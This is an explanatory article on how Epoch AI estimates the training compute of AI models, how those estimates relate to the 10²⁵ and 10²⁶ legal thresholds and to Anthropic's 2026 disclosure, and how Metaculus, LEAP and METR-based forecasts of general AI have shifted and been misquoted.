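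When a company discloses neither parameters nor tokens, Epoch can sometimes estimate training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the length of the training run, and the *utilisation*, the fraction of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. OpenAI published none of this for GPT-4. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, reported in July 2023 that OpenAI had used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their top speed. Those inputs give about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the 2.1 × 10²⁵ in Epoch's database.

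| Model | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 25,000 chips × 312 trillion per second × 95 days × 34% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

The first two rows use the developers' own figures. The third relies on a leak, and its inputs are less certain. If OpenAI had reached 45% utilisation instead of 34%, the compute estimate would be about a third higher. Neither the table nor a dot on a chart shows this difference in certainty.

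### Which models Epoch counts

Epoch AI finds models for its database through literature reviews, conference proceedings, highly cited papers and suggestions from individuals. According to *Inclusion*, part of the database's documentation, a model qualifies only if it is reliably documented, has a component that learns, and has actually been trained.

Most of the published trends use a smaller set of "notable" models. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, has many citations, had over a million monthly users, is historically significant or cost more than a million dollars to develop. Epoch also marks a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

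The criteria for "notable models" have changed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast built on Epoch's data, listed 1,000 citations as the qualifying number. The documentation now requires more than 5,000. Raising the threshold is reasonable because citation counts in the field keep growing, but it means two charts of "notable models" from different years may not show the same kind of model.

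Selection matters most for smaller systems. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10²³ operations, of which only 156 counted as notable. Coverage is better near the top, because a company that spends heavily on a model usually announces it. Even there, Epoch can't include models that companies keep secret, and it has no compute figure for many that it does include. Of 70 notable base models from 2023, 26 had none.

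Compute also helps determine which models count as notable, because expensive training is one of the criteria. The trend among notable models therefore reflects growth at the expensive and successful end of the field, not in AI computing as a whole, most of which goes to things other than well-known training runs.

### How large the errors can be

Epoch attaches a confidence label to its entries. It redefined the labels in terms of 90% confidence intervals in June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. "Confident" means the true value should lie within a factor of about 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 30.

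These ranges are wide, but they have little effect on the trend. Each step up the scale on Epoch's charts multiplies compute by ten, so a threefold error moves a dot by about half a step. With hundreds of dots spread over many steps, the errors mostly cancel if about as many estimates are too high as too low.

Errors in Epoch's estimates matter much more for a legal threshold than for a growth rate, because a threshold applies a fixed line to a single model. The database can therefore be poor evidence that a particular company is breaking the law, even though it can be very good evidence for a growth rate. Suppose Epoch puts a model at 2 × 10²⁵ and is "confident". The true value could be anywhere from 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model is over 10²⁵. To be fairly sure that a model exceeds 10²⁶, one would want a "confident" estimate of at least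 3 × 10²⁶. Around any threshold, "confident" estimates are inconclusive across about a ninefold range, which at recent rates equals almost a year and a half of growth in the largest training runs.

### From a doubling every 3.4 months to one every six

The first widely quoted growth rate for training compute came from *AI and Compute*, a blog post that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in May 2018. They estimated the operations used to train about fifteen well-known systems and found that the compute for the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. By comparison, chip density had historically doubled about every two years.

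Other publications soon repeated the figures. *Green AI*, a 2019 paper arguing for more efficient research, opened with the 300,000-fold increase. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2019 repeated the 3.4-month doubling time, and *MIT Technology Review* described the growth in a headline as "seven times faster" than before, which is 24 months divided by 3.4.

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues revised the rate in 2022, in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Their dataset, which became Epoch's database, covered 123 systems dating back to the 1950s. They found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. They also treated a group of very large models, starting in late 2015, as a separate trend with a doubling time of about ten months. Part of the disagreement with OpenAI comes from the periods covered. OpenAI's 2018 series ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing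 system that had used far more compute than almost any other system of its time, and this high endpoint made the trend line steeper.

| Source | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | about 205,000-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | about 6 months | 4-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 5.5 months | 4.6-fold | about 2,100-fold |

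Over five years, the older doubling time of 3.4 months predicts a hundred times as much compute as Epoch's 2025 estimate of about 6 months. In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology showed that if the older trend had continued, by 2026 the largest training run would have cost more than the US economy produces in a year. They concluded that the growth had to slow.

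It's hard to say whether the revision reached as many people as the original, because nobody seems to have compared their citation counts. The *AI Index*, which had been one of the main sources repeating the old number, switched to Epoch's data, and its 2025 edition gave a doubling time of about five months. But in April 2024 a World Economic Forum article about AI's energy use said the computing power needed to sustain AI's rise was doubling roughly every 100 days. That is 3.3 months, very probably the 2018 figure after several retellings. The figure was two years out of date by then, and the article applied it to the whole industry, although it originally described only the largest training runs.

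### Where the legal thresholds came from

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a law or order imposes duties. Three of them dominate the debate.

- **10²⁶, in the United States.** Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to inform the government about models above this line and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
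- **10²⁵, in the European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this line poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the line.
- **10²⁶, in California.** SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" this way and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework.

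New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, as the Chinese AI news site 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

No public document appears to show that Epoch's data produced these thresholds. The order and the two statutes don't name Epoch, or any other dataset, as the basis for their figures. The evidence for an influence is circumstantial, and it is stronger for Europe than for the United States. In December 2023 the European Commission explained that the 10²⁵ threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, which it identified as OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. OpenAI had never published GPT-4's compute, so the Commission must have relied on somebody's estimate or on a private disclosure. Epoch had published an estimate, but so had SemiAnalysis, and officials with the leaked figures could have calculated the total themselves.

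The American order gave no reason for choosing 10²⁶. It is a round number about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which suggests that the drafters wanted a threshold just above every existing model. The first model that Epoch estimated to be over 10²⁶ was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, released in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order.

The ideas may also have spread through personal contact that the documents don't record. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on compute trends, became a prominent researcher on how governments could regulate AI through computing power. Many of the people discussing thresholds therefore probably knew the data, but this doesn't show that the data led anyone to choose 10²⁶ over, say, 3 × 10²⁵.

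The history of the American threshold is clearer after 2023. California's legislature put 10²⁶ into an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and then into SB 53. Its appearance in a federal order, a California law and a New York law is therefore weak evidence that three groups of experts independently judged it the right threshold. The later drafters had good reasons to reuse it, because companies already knew it and a shared definition makes compliance simpler.

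None of these laws gives Epoch's estimates legal force. Developers calculate their own totals. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they can use either the parameters-and-tokens formula or the hardware method, and their estimate should be accurate to within 30%. That is easy for a company with its own training logs, but Epoch works from outside and often can't get within a factor of 3. Its figures are useful mainly to people without access to the logs, such as journalists, researchers and legislators who want to know how many models a rule will cover.

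### Forecasts of how many models a law will catch

In the May 2025 report, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed various training-compute thresholds by 2030. It first projected the compute of the largest training run from spending, hardware prices and training time. It then assumed that other models would be distributed below that maximum as they have been since 2010, and counted how many would exceed each threshold.

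If trends continued, Epoch expected about 10 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A "conservative" scenario, in which investment stalls at around $30 billion for a single computing cluster, gave 61 by 2030. An "aggressive" one, with a trillion-dollar cluster and more than fifty models a year near the top in training compute, gave 528. Epoch had lowered the spending assumptions in its median and aggressive scenarios because the first versions implied an unreasonable demand for electricity. It also asked 13 of its own staff for forecasts and chose scenarios that roughly matched the average forecast. The staff forecasts are a fair check on whether specialists find the projections plausible, but they add no evidence from outside the organisation.

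Kumar and Manning had published a similar forecast a month earlier. They expected 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148, and 165 above 10²⁵. A rough interpolation between Epoch's figures for 2027 and 2030 gives a little under 120 models above 10²⁶ at the end of 2028, which is within their interval. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. If the database overstates the compute of leading models, both will be too high. Kumar and Manning warn about selection effects in the data.

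They also tested a different kind of rule, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Under that rule, the number of models covered each year stays nearly flat, with a median of 14 to 16, while a fixed threshold covers more every year. Epoch similarly concluded from its own projection that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

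These counts do not match what the laws cover. Epoch counts distinct training runs and leaves out models that a company makes by further training an existing one. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, is V3 with additional training, so the two count as one. A law that treats each released version as a separate model could cover several times as many models as Epoch counts.

Both forecasts assumed that the most capable models would keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold would eventually cover too many of them. By the end of 2026, the more pressing worry was that such a threshold would miss models it should cover.

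### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which mainly answers an OpenAI proposal that AI companies slow down based on shared measurements. On the same day, fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish posted the compute figures on X. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, and many had used considerably fewer. McCandlish later clarified that the totals include the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. This matters for SB 53, which also counts that compute.

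Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have lately contributed more to the models' abilities than larger training runs. According to 机器之心, the article predicts that a developer might be able to stay at the front of the field without ever exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run, even if it placed no limits on the speed of its own research.

Kaplan had called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need huge amounts of it for experiments and for generating training data. Some of the coverage nevertheless concluded that chips matter less than people thought. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), led with the idea that AI can improve without piling up chips. Anthropic's spending supports Kaplan's view. Josh You of Epoch, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for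 the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% utilisation. At $2 an hour that costs $140 million, or less than 2% of what Anthropic spent in the quarter. A threshold for single training runs therefore misses nearly all of the company's computing.

Another change, easier to overlook, was in which models the claim covered. McCandlish's sentence was about most of the year's Claude models, including small and cheap ones. The Chinese financial wire 财联社 kept that sense in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026). But 机器之心, which quoted the sentence correctly in its text, wrote in a subheading that the *frontier-advancing* Claude models mostly stayed under 10²⁶, and backslashN did the same. Under the original wording, Anthropic's largest models could have used more. Another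 user, Vladimir_Nesov, pointed this out in the same thread about four hours later, suggesting that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could be above the line.

A similar correction had come in early 2025, after Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10²⁶-class model. Anthropic told him that it wasn't, and that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". Mollick added the correction to his piece, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted it on a widely read blog. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, which gave outsiders a reason to keep making high estimates of training compute.

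### What the disclosure means for Epoch's estimates

Epoch had not published a response by 5 December, the day after the announcement. Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and, according to reports of its statement, did not say whose estimates it meant. Epoch knows that most of its entries for the year's Claude models should be below 10²⁶, but not which ones or by how much, so it can't simply replace its numbers.

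One outside estimate shows how much these figures can change. Vladimir_Nesov had put the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, based partly on Anthropic's prices and probable profit margins. These give a rough idea of what the model costs to run, which helps in estimating its size and then how much text it was trained on. Vladimir_Nesov first guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, then revised these to 450 billion and 60 after the disclosure.

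With the first pair of inputs, the formula gives 78 trillion tokens and 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations. With the second, it gives 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter as many operations. Neither input changed by more than a factor of two, but a smaller model is also trained on less text, so an error in the model's estimated size affects the total both directly and through the number of tokens.

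Someone who estimates training compute from hardware also has to guess which number format the company used. Older chips can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with the more precise 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia's newest chips can perform over four times as many. SB 53's threshold counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so one training run could be above the threshold and another below it even though they cost the same.

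Anthropic's statement is worrying for Epoch's trend because the errors ran in one direction. A factor of 3 or 4 is within the range that Epoch allows for its less certain entries, but a shared tendency to guess high doesn't cancel out in a large dataset the way random errors do. Outsiders may have assumed that the newest leading models probably continued the earlier trend of using about four times more compute each year. If so, their estimates would repeat the old trend while appearing to be new evidence for it.

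Such overestimates probably have only a modest effect on the estimated growth rate. Even if every recent leading model, from every company, had used only a third of its estimated compute, while the figures from five years earlier were right, growth would fall from 4.6-fold to 3.7-fold a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 5.5 months to 6.4. The true correction should be smaller, because Anthropic is one company and the biggest runs in the database belong to several others. Overestimates matter more for Epoch's count of models over 10²⁶. Epoch expected about 30 by the start of 2027, and every Claude model wrongly placed above the line adds one to the count.

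Estimates of algorithmic progress would move the other way. Researchers usually infer this progress by estimating how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. If the newer model used a third of the compute they assumed, the improvement in algorithms was three times as large as they estimated.

In 2025 Epoch AI called training compute "a useful proxy" for capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers it an insufficient indicator. The two views are closer than they sound. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and is clearly better. But the leading models of a single year may be within a factor of ten of each other, and the quality of their algorithms and data can easily outweigh that difference. This is a problem for regulators, who have to set thresholds that separate these models.

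### What it means for the laws

According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models. McCandlish also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had already fallen outside regulation because of this threshold. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

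McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Companies don't often ask for rules that would cover more of their own products, so this gives the argument some credibility. Claiming greater efficiency is also good advertising to customers and investors.

Even if most Claude models fall below the threshold in California's SB 53, Anthropic may still be subject to the law's main duties, because those apply to developers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If even one of Anthropic's largest models exceeded that amount, the company still has to publish a safety framework. For its models below the threshold, it would avoid only the duties attached to particular models, such as publishing a transparency report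 at release. A competitor that kept every model below 10²⁶ would avoid all of these duties, and on Kaplan's account that is becoming possible for a company at the front of the field.

The EU's rules need less fixing than those that set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, so a model trained with "considerably less" than 10²⁶ can still exceed it, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold if their capabilities justify it.

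Lowering the American threshold tenfold would help for a limited time. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after about two years the new threshold would exempt models as capable as those the current one exempts now. It would also cover more models that nobody is worried about. Kumar and Manning forecast about twice as many models above 10²⁵ as above 10²⁶. Their alternative, a threshold tied to the largest training run, would still exempt some models from efficient developers, such as one that matched the best in the world on a twentieth of the compute. Regulators would need to know the size of the largest run too, which outsiders can now estimate with less confidence than they thought.

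McCandlish wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as compute. Such tests are closer to what people fear, but they take more work to apply and are easier to dispute. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, which is a decent reason to keep a compute threshold as a first filter, with some power to add models that fall below it, roughly as the EU has done.

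International agreements may face a harder problem, because some proposals depend on monitoring every cluster of computers large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN worried that this would become unworkable if smaller, unmonitored clusters were enough, and a commenter added that secret projects would be easier, so a pause in AI development couldn't last as long. Vladimir_Nesov was less alarmed. He guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that the year's improvements in training had cut the requirement by a factor of three. Matching that model would then still take about 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 32,000 H100 chips running for three months, which would be difficult to hide. His argument depends, however, on another outside estimate of a Claude model's training compute.

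## Metaculus and other forecasts of general AI

In January 2020, Metaculus began asking its users when a "weakly general" AI system will arrive. It added a harder question, about a "general" system, that August. People who quote the answers tend to call both of them forecasts of "AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Both questions were still open in December 2026, when the estimate for the harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, was 15 April 2030, based on about 1,900 forecasters.

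### How many forecasts become one date

A user who answers a date question spreads probability over the possible years. Metaculus then takes a median of the forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. The median limits the effect of extreme answers. If three equally weighted forecasts give an event chances of 80%, 60% and 20%, the median is 60%, and it stays at 60% if the lowest forecast drops to 1%. For date questions, the site also shows the quartiles, which are the dates by which users collectively give the event a 25% and a 75% chance of happening. Even if they are right about their uncertainty, the true date has a 50% chance of falling outside that range.

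The forecasts are not fully independent of one another. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, so that the earliest answers don't sway the next ones, but later forecasters can see it before they answer. Metaculus's background text for the "weakly general" question mentions a study in which half of AI researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040. If Metaculus forecasters and AI researchers give similar dates, some of the agreement may come from the forecasters having read the researchers' predictions.

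### What the two questions require

Each question requires a single integrated system to pass four tests. Both questions include a Turing test, in which judges talk with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine.

| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test at the level of the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
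| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd problems, which use common sense to settle what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average across a large set of academic subject tests |
| Maths or coding | A score of about 600 on the maths section of the SAT, the US college entrance test | 90% on interview-level programming problems, at the first attempt |
| Game or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions |

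Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a copy of the harder question that requires a 90% average across academic subjects and at least 75% on each one. A February 2026 copy of the Metaculus page has only the 90% average, so Metaculus seems to have dropped the minimum. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts.

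Neither list includes holding down a job, running a project for a month or doing original research, which many people would expect of AGI. Both lists also fall far short of HLMI, the standard in the AI Impacts survey. When the forecast for the easier question was 2036, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) warned that the question's tests required less than fully human-level intelligence.

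The tests can also be stricter than the label suggests. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, as Benjamin Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Yet the Metaculus question about a "weakly general" system remained open. The unmet condition appears to be the Atari game. In February, Ethan Mollick wrote that AI models had met the other three conditions, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus* [sic] *Bet Update* (2026). The article's headline described GPT-4.5 as nearing the milestone, but Mollick wrote that a different model had met each of the three conditions.

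Few people have a reason to teach a leading AI model to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the question could stay open long after such a system is possible. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether forecasters expect anyone to run the test. Charles Dillon reviewed Metaculus's AI forecasts for the think tank Rethink Priorities in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, and found that some had missed because nobody seemed to have tried the task.

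### The median date since 2020

The table shows the community's median, with the quartiles in brackets where they are available.

| Date of estimate | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | not yet asked |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | – |
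| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| Later in 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

Metaculus's forecast date for "weakly general" AI moved about 25 years closer between early 2020 and July 2023. By the second half of 2026, it had moved 20 months later, to 3 September 2027.

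In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus's harder question was 4 April 2030. By October it was more than three years later, and by December 2026 it was back within eleven days of the original date. Comparing only two of these months could therefore suggest growing scepticism, a dramatic shortening of timelines or almost no change. The number of forecasters also grew from about 1,500 to 1,900, so newcomers may account for some of the movement.

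### Who repeated the dates, and what they left out

The easier question produced the more exciting headlines. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reposts a news item that refers to "a weak human-like AI in January 2026". The headline left out "weak", and neither the headline nor that sentence gave the quartiles. January 2026 passed without the question resolving. A median leaves a 50% chance of a later date, so this doesn't show that the forecast was bad, but someone who saw only the headline would reasonably think Metaculus had been wrong.

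People also confuse the two questions. Longterm Wiki's summary of expert opinion on AGI gives a Metaculus median of November 2027 and adds that Metaculus "dropped from 50 years to 5 years since 2020". This appears to combine the easier question's date with the harder question's history. November 2027 fits the easier question, but its forecast seems to have started at about 30 years, not 50. The drop to five years fits the harder question, whose forecast was about five years away in early 2025. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post, makes a similar mistake by attributing the two-hour Turing test to the easier question.

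The 50-to-5 line had appeared in a March 2025 article by Todd for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Todd told readers that the definition was too strict in some respects and too loose in others, but the wiki's summary leaves out that warning. ARK Invest, an American fund manager, charted the falling estimates for investors and projected an even earlier date if forecasters kept overestimating the time remaining. The later moves in 2025 show why extrapolating the crowd's past revisions is risky.

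Other sources reported a range of dates but mixed forecasts that used different definitions. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post, reported that Metaculus gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which is more informative than a single date. But it listed these figures under "AGI timeline" with predictions by Elon Musk, the head of Google DeepMind and the AI Impacts survey, as if all were forecasting the same event. *When Will We Get AGI?*, a dashboard archived by Longterm Wiki, likewise presents Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi as multiple forecasting sources. At least one Manifold market copies Metaculus's question and resolves by the same criteria, so the list can make the sources look more varied than they are.

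Even a test of the forecast can leave out its criteria. When the easier question's median was 18 October 2025, a Manifold user opened a market called *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* to see whether the forecast would prove right. The market was to resolve according to whether "industry experts" agreed, a much vaguer standard than the question's four tests, though one trader still bet against it because of one of those tests, *Montezuma's Revenge*.

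A few sentences are enough to quote these forecasts properly. One post archived by Longterm Wiki, for example, lists all four tests for "general" AI and gives a median forecast of mid-2030, with quartiles of December 2026 and March 2039.

Having criteria is an advantage, even when people ignore them. The last of nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is just "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), Jason Lee asks how anyone could mark this right or wrong without a definition. Benaich grades his own predictions, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous year's ten. But for this one, he would have to decide what counts as AGI after making the prediction.

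### How accurate the crowd has been

In 2023, Metaculus analysed its record on AI, using 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions answered with a number or date. It scored the yes-or-no forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. The community prediction scored 0.207, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On the other questions, its error was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range.

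Metaculus published this analysis partly to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance", which relied on a subset of the questions. The rebuttal holds up, but 0.207 is only a modest improvement on the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. The improvement also shrinks for forecasts made longer before a question resolves. A year before resolution, the community scored 0.254 on AI questions, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although there were only 13 such questions. Its score a year before resolution on 334 questions about all subjects was 0.145.

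Dillon's earlier review found that the crowd was overconfident in its numerical forecasts. Of 16 numerical results, 14 fell outside the crowd's middle 50% range, compared with about eight expected from a well-calibrated crowd. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss at least that many about once in 480 tries. The errors split evenly between too fast and too slow.

Date questions were harder to assess because only 7 of 41 had resolved. Six of the seven events came earlier than the median forecast, but this is weak evidence of bias, since early events are the first to resolve. Dillon also checked five events that the crowd had given at least a 75% chance of happening by then, and only two had happened. A question author promised to resolve up to 40 overdue questions within weeks but had not done so 18 months later.

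Forecasters have had no feedback on the two general-AI questions because Metaculus scores a forecast only once its question resolves. Metaculus has scheduled both to close around 2200 if they don't resolve sooner. Someone whose forecasts have been badly wrong since 2020 has therefore not been penalized yet. Metaculus cautioned that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

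Accuracy on short-range forecasts doesn't settle whose date for human-level AI to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Half expected human-level AI by 2030, and they did about as well on questions about AI benchmarks as the people who expected it later.

Those respondents were mostly early in their careers, and three-quarters gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 38% gave it at least a 10% chance. Metaculus probably has some of the same self-selection, since people with no interest in AI have little reason to spend time on these questions. Anthony Aguirre, one of Metaculus's two founders, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the dangers of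 AI.

An unrepresentative crowd can still forecast well. The AI Digest group's median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual best score was 40.7%. But the same group expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

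The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, selects its participants instead of letting anyone join. It compares subject experts with *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. In its first large exercise on these subjects, a four-month tournament in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast catastrophic risks and debated one another's reasons, as Hadshar (2023) describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The superforecasters gave about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2050, and about a 75% chance by 2100.

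Its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in 2025 and surveys the same people repeatedly. The second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Fewer than a quarter of the experts were computer scientists, and the rest were industry professionals, economists and think-tank staff.

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

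Both dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The panellists first estimated the chance of this, with a median of 80%, and then named the year assuming it happens. On that assumption, the experts' chance reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives 40% and 60%, so without the assumption the chance reaches 50% around 2057. Lee's article gives 2050 as LEAP's median without mentioning the condition.

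Metaculus's forecast of 2030 and LEAP's of 2050 are compatible because they concern different events. A system could pass exams, hold a convincing conversation and build a model car years before it outperformed most lawyers and accountants at nearly everything they do. The gap between the dates doesn't measure how much the two groups would disagree about the same event.

A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post, pointed out that the institute had reported the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress without explaining that these were the chances of each scenario being the best match for reality. A scenario can be the best match without coming true in full. The institute agreed to correct the omission in a later version.

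So far the panel has mostly been too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published its solution less than a year later. That is consistent with a 60% forecast, but Todd, a panel member, had given only a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. AI researchers were further off. Todd cites AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, published on its website in September 2026, in which their median date for a similar milestone was about 2054.

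Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. These misses suggest that LEAP's AGI dates may also be too late. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and such effects are closer to what LEAP means by AGI than a maths benchmark is.

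### Forecasts made from METR's chart

LEAP's eighth survey also asked about METR's time horizons. METR usually quotes the length of task that an AI can complete 50% of the time, but LEAP used a stricter 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

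Those answers closely resemble METR's own trend. At one doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to 3.4 by the end of December, after 1.2 doublings. Panellists may have reasoned in other ways, but simply extending METR's trend gives the experts' figure.

On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was within the expected range of three to four hours but below the median for experts and superforecasters. Todd instead dates the milestone to April, and gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* (2026), an AI-generated article that relies on a social media post by Mollick, dates it to late May. The article also concludes that the gap between expert judgement and AI capability had "collapsed to roughly three weeks", which treats the time between a forecast and a result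 as a measure of ability.

Ajeya Cotra of METR made a similar forecast from the 50% figures. Cotra has a good record and came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest 50% time horizon in mid-January at about five hours. It had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, and gave a likely range of 15 to 40 hours.

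By early March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra changed her forecast to more than 100 hours. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the test had few very long tasks left and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the model had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. She also pointed to evidence beyond METR's data, such as AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler.

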